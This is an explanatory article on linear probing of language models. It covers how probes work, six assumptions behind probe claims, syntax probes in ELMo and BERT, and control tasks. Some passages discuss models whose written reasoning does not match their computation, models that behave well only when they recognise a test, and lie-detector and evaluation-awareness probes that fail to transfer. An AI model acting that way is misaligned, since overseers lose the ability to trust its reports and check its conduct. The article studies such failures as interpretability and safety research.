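# How linguistic probing became a premise of interpretability for AI safety

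## What a probe is and what people infer from one

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal computations. A researcher records the numbers the network computes while it processes some text, then trains a small separate classifier, the *probe*, to predict a chosen property of the text from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well on text it was not trained on, the researcher concludes that the numbers carry information about the property. In the late 2010s, language researchers used probes to look for grammar inside language models and found a good deal of it. People working on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, later used probes and related methods to investigate what a model knows, what it leaves unsaid and whether it is deceiving someone. The method is mathematically simple, but it is harder to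 say what a good score shows, because that depends on assumptions the score does not test.

### Layers and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a stack of *layers*. For each token, a layer takes a list of numbers, combines it with information from the lists of earlier tokens, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* on OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence produces 640 activations in this model, or more than three million numbers.

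Nobody assigns a meaning to any of these numbers. They result from training, which adjusts the network's *weights*, the quantities that determine how each layer transforms any input, to improve its predictions. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Different kinds of sentences then form clouds of points, and a probe is trained to find a boundary between the clouds.

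### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations show that the main verb of a sentence is in the past tense. She collects sentences and labels each one z = 1 for past tense and z = 0 for anything else. She freezes the network's weights so that training the probe cannot change the activations it measures. She then runs every sentence through the network and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

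A linear probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a list w, and one extra number b. Its output is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The term w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid maps that sum into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the verb is past. For a property with more than two values, a table of weights W replaces the list w and a function called softmax replaces the sigmoid, which gives Alain and Bengio's formula, softmax(Wh + b).

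Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize the average of −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)] over the training sentences. This average is near zero when p is close to the correct label for every sentence, and it grows very large when p is close to the wrong one. If w and b start at zero, every p starts at 0.5. Each sentence then changes w by an amount proportional to (z − p)h, so past-tense sentences add a multiple of their activations to w and the other sentences subtract one. These changes shrink as p approaches z. The problem is convex, which means the fitting cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The researcher then tests the probe on *held-out* sentences, which she did not use in the fitting.

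In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers. Training on other sentences has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The probe guesses "past" whenever p is above 0.5, which happens when w·h + b is above zero.

| Held-out sentence | h | True tense | w·h + b | p | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She walked home. | (3, 1) | past | 4 | 0.98 | past |
| They sang. | (2, 1) | past | 2 | 0.88 | past |
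| He left early. | (1, 2) | past | −1 | 0.27 | present |
| The dog barks. | (0, 1) | present | −2 | 0.12 | present |
| I need help. | (1, 0) | present | 1 | 0.73 | past |

*Accuracy* is the share of correct guesses, here three out of five, or 60%. *AUROC* is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The three past sentences and two present ones make six pairs, and the past sentence scores higher in every pair except "He left early" and "I need help", so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

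AUROC measures only how the scores rank the sentences, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold. Changing b from −1 to 0.5 raises every score by 1.5. "He left early" is now on the correct side of zero, so accuracy rises to 80%, but the AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order of the sentences has not changed. Accuracy can also mislead when one class is much more common than the other. If nine sentences in ten are present tense, a classifier that always guesses "present" has an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of 0.5.

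The table also shows why researchers talk about directions. An activation of (4, 3) would get the same score as (3, 1), since only movement along w changes this probe's score. A *direction* is a fixed vector in activation space, and the *projection* of an activation onto it is how far along the direction the activation lies. Researchers take the projection as the measure of a concept, but calling w "the past-tense direction" is already an interpretation.

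### Six assumptions between a score and a claim

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, pointed out that a probe's score depends on the network, the probe and the data used to train each. But researchers had drawn different conclusions from good scores. Some took them as a measure of a representation's quality, some as evidence that a property was easy to extract, and some as evidence of how the network did its own task. One team trained a successful tense probe and concluded that their network was "storing readable tense information". Such claims rest on six assumptions, and a past-tense probe can score well even if any one of them is false.

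The *presence assumption* is that the information a probe detects comes from the network's activations and not from the probe itself. An activation for "sang" usually still identifies the word, so a probe with enough adjustable weights can use its labels to memorize a list (sang, past; sings, present). If the test sentences reuse the same verbs, the probe will score well, although it learned which forms are past from its labels. A probe can also score above chance on an untrained network. Rubin and colleagues altered the activations of one sentence out of nine and trained a probe to identify which one. The probe was right 37.2% of the time on a version of OLMo 3 32B with random weights, against 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. The trace of the alteration was in the activations, so the presence assumption literally held, but training had not put it there. The usual remedy is a *control*,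 a comparison that shows what score a probe would reach if the network had not learned the property.

The *linearity assumption* is that a simple, usually linear, reader can recover the information. Alain and Bengio illustrated it with a photograph of a lion beside a hex dump, which shows an image file's raw contents as characters. The dump holds at least as much information as the photograph, but people can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, a layer can't add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, but it can put that information into a form that is easier for a linear probe to use. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they listed.

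Suppose activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) go with past-tense verbs, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with present-tense ones. No straight line sorts more than three of the four correctly. A probe with an extra layer could sort them all, and anyone who saw only its score might wrongly infer that a past-tense direction exists. In practice, a linear probe is often enough. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear tense probes on two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025). The probes reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 1.0 on both. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes a theory of why networks so often arrange information linearly.

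The *use assumption* is that the network relies on the information when it produces its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this for tense in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every sentence in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A tense probe reached 82.8% accuracy on one of these networks and 82.9% on a matching network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In another experiment, on the full training data, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the same kind of network started with random vectors. These networks were small and of an older type than today's language models, but the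 reasoning does not depend on network size.

The *identity assumption* is that a probe reads the concept its labels name and not something that correlates with it. If the past-tense sentences came from newspapers and the present-tense ones from instruction manuals, the probe may have learned to recognize newspapers, and testing it on held-out sentences from the same two sources will not reveal this. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests that separate truth and lies from correlated features. In one test, the model has to compute 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer is given in round brackets, (13), and a false one in the requested form, [11], so a probe that tracks whether the model followed instructions will favor the false one. All eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the tests.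 *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may likewise track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

The *ownership assumption* is that a probe detects the model's own view, not that of a person or character the model represents. This distinction rarely matters for tense, but it can. In "They put the cups away", the verb could be past or present. If a pupil in a story insists that the sentence is about the present, an activation recorded on the pupil's line may encode the pupil's reading. People who make the ownership assumption would then attribute that reading to the model, even if the probe is very accurate on ordinary sentences.

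In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated true from false yes/no answers in an empty conversation. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On questions related to that conversation, the true answers moved to the "false" end of the direction and the false answers to the "true" end, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. They read this as consistent with a model playing a role. The projection alone does not show whether the model's view changed or the direction had begun to track the view of a character it was playing.

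The last assumption is the *transfer assumption*, that a probe trained where labels are available stays accurate where they are not. A tense probe trained on edited news prose may do well on more news prose and badly on text messages. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one direction meant to detect when a model takes its input for a test had an AUROC of 0.931 on a benchmark of reasoning puzzles but below 0.5 on a collection of real user conversations. Its median AUROC over four test sets was 0.485, no better than guessing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar problems with long inputs and conversations of many turns. Transfer matters most where it is hardest to check, because a researcher with labels for the new setting could train a new probe there.

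### Decoding and intervening

Everything so far concerns *decoding*, which means predicting a property from a network's activations without changing them. An *intervention* changes the activations inside a running network to test whether its output changes as predicted. Even accurate decoding does not show that the use assumption holds, because later layers may not use what the probe found.

One intervention erases a direction from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives the formula h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For "She walked home" in the table, h·w = 5 and ‖w‖² = 5, so the new activation is (3, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 2). Every activation now gets the same score, b, so the probe can no longer distinguish the tenses. The researcher then runs the remaining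 layers. If the model starts to make tense errors, the erased information probably mattered, though imprecise erasure can also damage other information. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

*Steering* adds a direction instead of removing one. Adding w to the activation of "The dog barks" gives (2, 0) and raises the probe's p from 0.12 to 0.95, but this calculation doesn't show whether the model would then write in the past tense. Klerings and colleagues tested steering on two models by adding tense directions, computed by a method related to probing, at each step while the models wrote. When the task was to write any sentence, the output had the intended tense and stayed well formed in 94% of cases for one model and 96% for the other. These figures are for the best layer and strength they found, and they judged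 the tense of the output with their own probes. On tasks where the model had to repeat or rewrite a given sentence, success with tense reached 73% at best. Steering also had side effects. Asked for a single sentence, one model wrote about a sunset over the ocean, but when steered toward the present tense, it wrote as a 25-year-old woman describing her diet.

Which of these assumptions a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Explaining why a model did something requires the use assumption. An alarm that flags suspicious activations for a person to examine can work without it, as long as the identity and transfer assumptions hold. Barez and colleagues accordingly accept probing for early detection and for generating hypotheses, but consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probing results.

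### Why safety researchers look inside

Safety researchers care about probes because a model's words may not match what it computes. A model might behave well only when it recognizes a test, and its written reasoning may be a poor guide to how it reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model whose explanation of √144 included the step "144 = 12 × 12"; with that step deleted, the model still answered 12. Rubin and colleagues, with their nine altered sentences, found that early in training a probe located the alteration 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered YES every time, though half the conclusions were invalid. A linear probe on its activations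 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but most of that information was also available in the model's output. Its scores for YES and NO already ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, and only the threshold was badly placed, as with b in the table above. Shifting the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% with no access to its internals.

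## Grammar found inside ELMo and BERT, 2015 to 2019

The first probes in language research had nothing to do with safety. By 2015 several teams were producing *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of perhaps two hundred numbers. They often judged an embedding by putting it into a larger system, such as a program that parses sentences, and checking whether that system improved. But researchers could learn little about what the numbers contained from a half-percentage-point gain in a parser. Training a small classifier on the numbers themselves was a more direct test.

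### Word vectors, translation networks and sentence vectors

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on word vectors in seven languages, from Basque to Swedish. Each classifier received the vector of a single word and predicted a grammatical property such as part of speech, case or tense. Köhn compared the results with two reference scores. The lower one came from always guessing the most common class. The upper one was the best score possible when a word has the same vector in every sentence, so that a classifier can do no better than always give "put" its most frequent tense. The better embeddings came close to the upper score on every property. An earlier team had sorted word vectors into a thousand clusters and assigned a part of speech to each, with an accuracy of 81.1% or 85.8% depending on a training setting. Köhn's classifier reached 94.4% with either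 setting.

He then drew a conclusion about geometry. A linear classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. If two points both score higher for "verb" than for "noun", the gap between the two scores stays positive along the straight line between them, because it changes at a constant rate. Every point on that line therefore also counts as a verb. This means each class occupies one region without dents or holes, and high accuracy means that most verbs lie together in such a region. Köhn called this "a fairly strong statement about the structure of the vector space". It describes where words lie, not what any system does with the vectors.

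In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, from the same conference, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) looked for facts rather than grammar. They trained logistic regression, the linear probe of the previous section, to predict entries in the online database FreeBase from the word vectors of 260 countries, and tested it on countries left out of training. On yes/no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank, it was right 90% of the time. Always guessing the more common value gave 86%, and a model given the database entries themselves as input reached 96%. On numerical attributes, the typical error in a country's rank fell from 35% to 22% of the length of the list.

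Two of the numerical attributes show how a label can mislead. The probe predicted telephone calling codes very well, because codes beginning with 2 belong to Africa and codes beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe. It did worse than the baseline on three-digit ISO country codes, which follow roughly alphabetical order. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which people mention a country, which indicate its region but not its place in the alphabet. The "calling code" probe was in effect predicting geography, an error of the kind the identity assumption rules out.

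Other researchers applied the method to networks that process whole sentences. A neural translation system converts a sentence from one language into another without a component for grammar. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) classified the internal states of such a system by grammatical property to find out whether it had learned grammar as a by-product, and if so, what kind and how much. Adi and colleagues (2017) and Conneau and colleagues (2018) probed *sentence embeddings*, single vectors that each stand for an entire sentence, for simple properties such as length, tense and the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure.

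Researchers drew stronger conclusions from good probing scores over time, as the phrases Belinkov collected show. Conneau and colleagues took their successful tense probe to mean that the network stored readable information. Adi and colleagues reasoned from failure that a property no classifier can predict "is not encoded in the representation", or at least, they added, not in a useful way. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) preferred linear probes because a more complex one might pick up "features that are not actually used by the network". That preference only makes sense if a linear probe's success is a sign that the network uses the feature. So within a few years authors had gone from saying that a classifier could predict tense to saying that the network stored it, and then to treating a linear probe's success as evidence that the network used a feature, which only an intervention could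 have shown.

### Probing ELMo and BERT layer by layer

A word embedding gives "bank" the same vector in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. ELMo, released in 2018, and BERT, which followed within a year, are *contextual encoders*, which give each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. ELMo is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, in both directions. BERT has the stacked layers described in the previous section, but each layer combines information from words on both sides. ELMo was trained to predict words from their neighbors, while BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of English to fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence follows another. When researchers built other language systems on these encoders, results improved across a wide range of tasks, and they wanted to know why.

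Peters and colleagues (2018) found that in ELMo-style networks, lower layers carried more information about local grammar and higher layers more about meaning. For example, probes could identify phrases such as "a global brand" from lower layers than they could *coreference*, where two expressions refer to the same thing, such as "it" and "Disney".

Ian Tenney and colleagues made such comparisons systematic with *edge probing*, introduced in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). Edge probing turns different grammatical tasks into the same task, labeling one stretch of text or a pair of them. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", a probe might have to label "Disney" as an organization, or label "Disney" and "it" as referring to the same thing. The probe receives only the vectors for the words inside the marked stretches, so if it links "it" to "Disney", the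 encoder must already have put information about the rest of the sentence into those vectors.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) applied edge probing to the 24 layers of BERT-large on eight tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to coreference. Older language software was a pipeline of separate programs that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom. The paper used two measures to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

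For the *center of gravity*, a probe receives a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights in training. If the weight on layer ℓ is s_ℓ and the weights sum to 1, the center of gravity is the sum of ℓ · s_ℓ, the average layer on which the probe relies. For the *expected layer*, the researchers train a series of probes. The first receives only layer 0, which holds the word vectors before any context, the second receives layers 0 and 1, and so on. They credit each layer with the improvement from adding it. Suppose the F1 scores are 60, 75, 85 and 85 for layers 0 to 3. The gains are 15, 10 and 0, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains, (1 × 15 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 0) / 25 = 1.4.

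Both measures put the tasks in the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. But they placed the tasks at different depths, with most of the gains in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics, and 89% of part-of-speech tags were already right at layer 0. Grammatical information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly all of them. BERT-base, with 12 layers, showed the same general order.

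Individual sentences often departed from the average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the early probes labeled "toronto" as a place. According to Tenney and colleagues' poster for the paper, by layer 2 or 3 the semantic role probes had labeled "toronto" as the thing smoked, and between layers 3 and 7 the entity label changed from place to organization (the sports team). In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the label of "today" changed from a date to part of an organization's name. In these sentences a later stage appears to have helped correct an earlier one, which is the reverse of a pipeline's order. The label changes are differences between the predictions of separately trained probes, so it takes a further inference to say that BERT itself revised its analysis.

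The paper warned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used", but its title was more memorable than its qualifications. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call the *pipeline hypothesis*, the claim that BERT processes linguistic properties in the classical order, an early and influential argument. They also give the strong form of the assumption behind such work, which is that a model represents a property "if and only if this property can be consistently predicted from embeddings". In a pipeline, however, each step uses the output of the one before, and the two measures show only the depth at which probes can read each kind of information.

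The order held up fairly well in other versions of BERT. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) tested a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one on four tasks and found roughly the same order in both, though the most informative layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model. It also found that part-of-speech information was spread more widely across layers than the best-scoring layer would suggest. This weakens the idea that each layer handles one stage more than it weakens the average order.

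### The structural probe

In edge probing, the probe is given the marked words and predicts a label. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) posed a more demanding test, whether the vectors of a sentence contain its whole grammatical structure. The paper used a kind of *parse tree* that links each word to the word it depends on. In "Dogs near cats bark", the verb "bark" is the root, "dogs" depends on "bark", "near" depends on "dogs", and "cats" depends on "near". The distance between two words is the number of links between them. "Cats" and "bark" are adjacent in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, because it is the dogs that bark.

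A tree can be rebuilt from its distances, since the words one step apart are exactly the ones that it joins. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for those distances in the vectors. A vector must also encode a word's meaning and much else, so they didn't expect the raw distances between vectors to match. Their probe is a matrix B, a table of weights that turns each activation h into a new list of numbers Bh. The aim is that, for words i and j,

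‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of steps between i and j in the tree,

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. Training adjusts B to minimize the absolute difference between the two sides over all pairs of words in each sentence. The total for a sentence is divided by the square of its length, so that long sentences, which have many more pairs, do not dominate. One matrix has to serve for every sentence.

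In this example, the words have invented activations of four numbers each: dogs (0, 0, 0, 5), near (1, 0, 0, 0), cats (1, 1, 0, 5) and bark (0, 0, 1, 1). The fourth number represents something other than grammar. The matrix B keeps the first three numbers and drops the fourth.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, near | 1 | 26 | 1 |
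| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| dogs, bark | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| near, cats | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| near, bark | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| cats, bark | 3 | 19 | 3 |

To get a tree from the distances, Hewitt and Manning compute the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Before B is applied, it joins dogs to cats, near to bark and dogs to bark, and only the last of these links is correct. Afterwards, it joins the three pairs at distance 1, which is the true tree. The *attachment score*, the share of correct links ignoring their direction, rises from 33% to 100%. A trained B generally mixes all the numbers instead of dropping some, but the principle is the same.

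In the transformed space of the example, each link is at a right angle to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths add up along a path, as steps in a tree do. Unsquared distances can't match a tree exactly if any word has three or more neighbors. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice.

Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, because the link between "dogs" and "bark" has the same length from either end. To find the direction, a second probe learns a matrix B for which ‖Bh‖² approximates a word's depth, the number of steps from the root: 0 for "bark", 1 for "dogs", 2 for "near" and 3 for "cats". In any linked pair, the deeper word depends on the other.

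Hewitt and Manning trained both probes on parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on others. The table gives the attachment score and the share of sentences in which the depth probe identified the right root.

| What the probe had to work with | Attachment score | Root correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word order only: each word joined to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's layer 0, which has no context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
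| Layer 0, averaged over the sentence with nearby words counting most | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Layer 0, passed through a recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

The most informative comparison is the fourth row, a random recurrent layer the same size as ELMo's that mixes in context but has learned nothing. It still reached 59.8%, so about 17 points of ELMo's 77.0% depended on ELMo's training and the rest didn't. The baselines also support Hewitt and Manning's claim that their probe is too simple to learn parsing by itself, because a probe that could learn parsing would have done well on any reasonably informative vectors.

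They wrote that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the geometry of these networks, but "most of the tree" would have been safer, because at 82.5% accuracy about one link in six is wrong. A twenty-word sentence has nineteen links, so an average of three would be misplaced, and a fully correct tree for a long sentence must be uncommon. The trees needed surprisingly little room, though. When the researchers limited how many numbers Bh could contain, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128, although the original vectors had 768 or 1,024.

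### Why the result impressed people

ELMo and BERT were trained without parse trees. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) recounts that for much of the history of language processing, researchers wrote grammar rules by hand, and critics dismissed neural networks as mere statistical approximations of how people use language. Tenney and colleagues raised the same doubt when they asked whether BERT had learned linguistic abstractions or only complicated statistics about which words occur together. A parse tree is a good test of the difference because two words can be neighbors in a sentence but far apart in its tree, or the reverse.

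Hewitt's post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains how a network might learn grammar from prediction alone. Suppose a story begins "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one out of food, so a sensible continuation has the chef stock up and return to the restaurant. A network that connected "was" with "store" would predict the wrong kind of continuation. In the parse tree, "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away. Tracking the tree, or something that resembles it, therefore improves a network's predictions.

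Hewitt notes in the post that researchers want to know whether a model has learned a phenomenon, but use a probe to answer a substitute question: "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?" He also tried sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The reconstructed trees contained links that no parser would produce, such as one between "the" and a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together.

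Researchers have since extended the structural probe. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances were designed to capture whether a link exists, but not its type or direction, and adds both with the *polar probe*. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies both probes to newer and larger models. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected layer to track how a tree builds up layer by layer.

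*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) was the most useful follow-up on whether models use the grammar that probes find. It applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to GPT-2, which predicts each word from only the words before it. The distances recovered from the largest GPT-2 correlated with those in the true tree as well as BERT-base's did (0.85 for both). This is surprising because GPT-2 can't revise a word's vector when later words change the meaning of the sentence. In "Even though the band left the party went on", a reader first takes "the party" as what the band left, until "went" rules that out. The tree recovered from GPT-2 also joined "party" to "left" until that point. The vector for "went" was then closer to "party" than the vector for "left" was, so the minimum spanning tree changed although none of the earlier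 vectors had.

Eisape and colleagues later built probes for incomplete syntax trees and used them to alter GPT-2's activations, which steered its behavior. The 2019 papers lacked this kind of intervention. A more flexible probe also parsed better than one built on Hewitt and Manning's distances, and they concluded that GPT-2's representation of grammar may not be geometric at all. A linear map can therefore recover much of a tree without being the best description of how the network stores it.

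### From grammar to facts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) used the word "probing" for a different method. Gupta and colleagues had recovered facts about countries by training a classifier on word vectors. Without training a classifier, Petroni and colleagues turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked which words BERT ranked as most likely to fill it. BERT recalled facts about as well as older systems designed to extract them from text, even when those systems had some help, though it did much better on some kinds of fact than on others.

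The method trains no classifier on labels, so the answers must come from the model itself, and the assumption that the information is present there isn't in doubt. But the method depends on what the model outputs. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the fact or only that the sentence was badly phrased, and a fact that never affects the output goes undetected. Researchers were also now testing for facts rather than grammar. Unlike a parse tree, which describes a sentence, "Dante was born in Florence" is a claim about the world that can be true or false. Once researchers spoke of a network's knowledge in that sense, it was natural to ask whether its answers always matched what it knew.

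Of the six assumptions, the grammar probes tested presence and linearity most directly. An untrained recurrent layer scored 17 points lower than ELMo under the same probe, and a linear map into 64 or 128 dimensions recovered most of the links in a syntax tree. Tenney and colleagues said they had not tested use, and evidence on that from interventions on GPT-2 came three years later.

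## How language researchers tested their own probes, 2018 to 2021

Much of the early criticism of probing came from people who used probes themselves. John Hewitt built the structural probe for syntax trees and, in the same year, published a paper on how easily a probe can learn a task by itself. Between 2018 and 2021, he and others devised ways to check what a good probe score means. Some checks changed the network or the labels, others changed the test sentences, and the last ones altered a network's activations as it ran.

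### Probing a network that has learned nothing

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared how much grammar networks learn from different kinds of training. Zhang and Bowman trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including translation and next-word prediction, the task of a language model. They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, and its *supertag*, which also records how the word combines with those around it, with 1,327 possible tags. The probes did better on language models than on translation systems, even when the translation systems had seen five times as many sentences.

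For comparison, they ran the same probes on untrained networks with random weights. The table shows the accuracy of probes on the first layer. The simplest baseline gives each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Label | Share of labeled sentences used to train the probe | Most frequent tag for the word | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
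| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.0% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the labeled data available to the probe, training the network seems to have added only three points of accuracy in tagging parts of speech. A probe can do this well on a network with random weights because a random layer scrambles the words of a sentence without losing them. Given some 40,000 labeled sentences, a probe with 1,000 units can learn to recognize a word and its neighbors and memorize which tags go with which combinations. With about 400 sentences, it sees too few combinations, and its accuracy drops below the baseline.

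Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to name a nearby word from a list of about a thousand. The probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. So the trained networks had lost some information about exactly which words were nearby, and their advantage on grammar can't have come from retaining those words better.

The test shows that part of a probing score may not come from training the language model, but the size of that part varies. On parts of speech, training the model added either 3 or 20 points, depending on how many labeled sentences the probe received. Researchers have since run the same comparison on sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for splitting activations into candidate features.

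### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomized the labels. To build a *control task* for parts of speech, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each distinct word and used it for every occurrence. If "ran" drew the tag for adjectives, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. No network learns such a rule from English text, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. The tag has to be fixed for each word because, if each occurrence drew a new one, there would be nothing to learn and all probes would do equally badly on new sentences.

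They defined the *selectivity* of a probe as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows this calculation for several probes on ELMo's first layer. A *multilayer* probe has an extra layer of units between the activation and the output, which lets it learn curved boundaries. A *bilinear* probe uses a single matrix of weights to score a pair of words.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
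|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Multilayer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Multilayer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Which word each word depends on | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Which word each word depends on | Multilayer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the large multilayer probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the control task. A researcher who saw only the multilayer probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real task could not tell how much of it reflected ELMo. In the control version of the dependency task, each word followed one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The multilayer probe was slightly more accurate on this control task than on real English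 dependencies.

Linear probes were the most selective, but even they memorized enough to reach 71.2% accuracy on random tags. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, switches off random parts of it during training. It didn't make the multilayer probes more selective on parts of speech, but shrinking their hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

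Selectivity also changed how ELMo's layers compared. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network. By accuracy, the second layer was barely better than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there can rely on it more. If so, any ranking of layers by probing accuracy, including the evidence for a pipeline inside BERT, may partly reflect how easily probes can memorize words from each layer. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had.

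Control tasks work for properties of single words, but Belinkov noted that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the premise that accuracy on random labels can come only from the probe.

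Researchers still use selectivity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied the original method to part-of-speech tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted it to probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained a second set of probes on them. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

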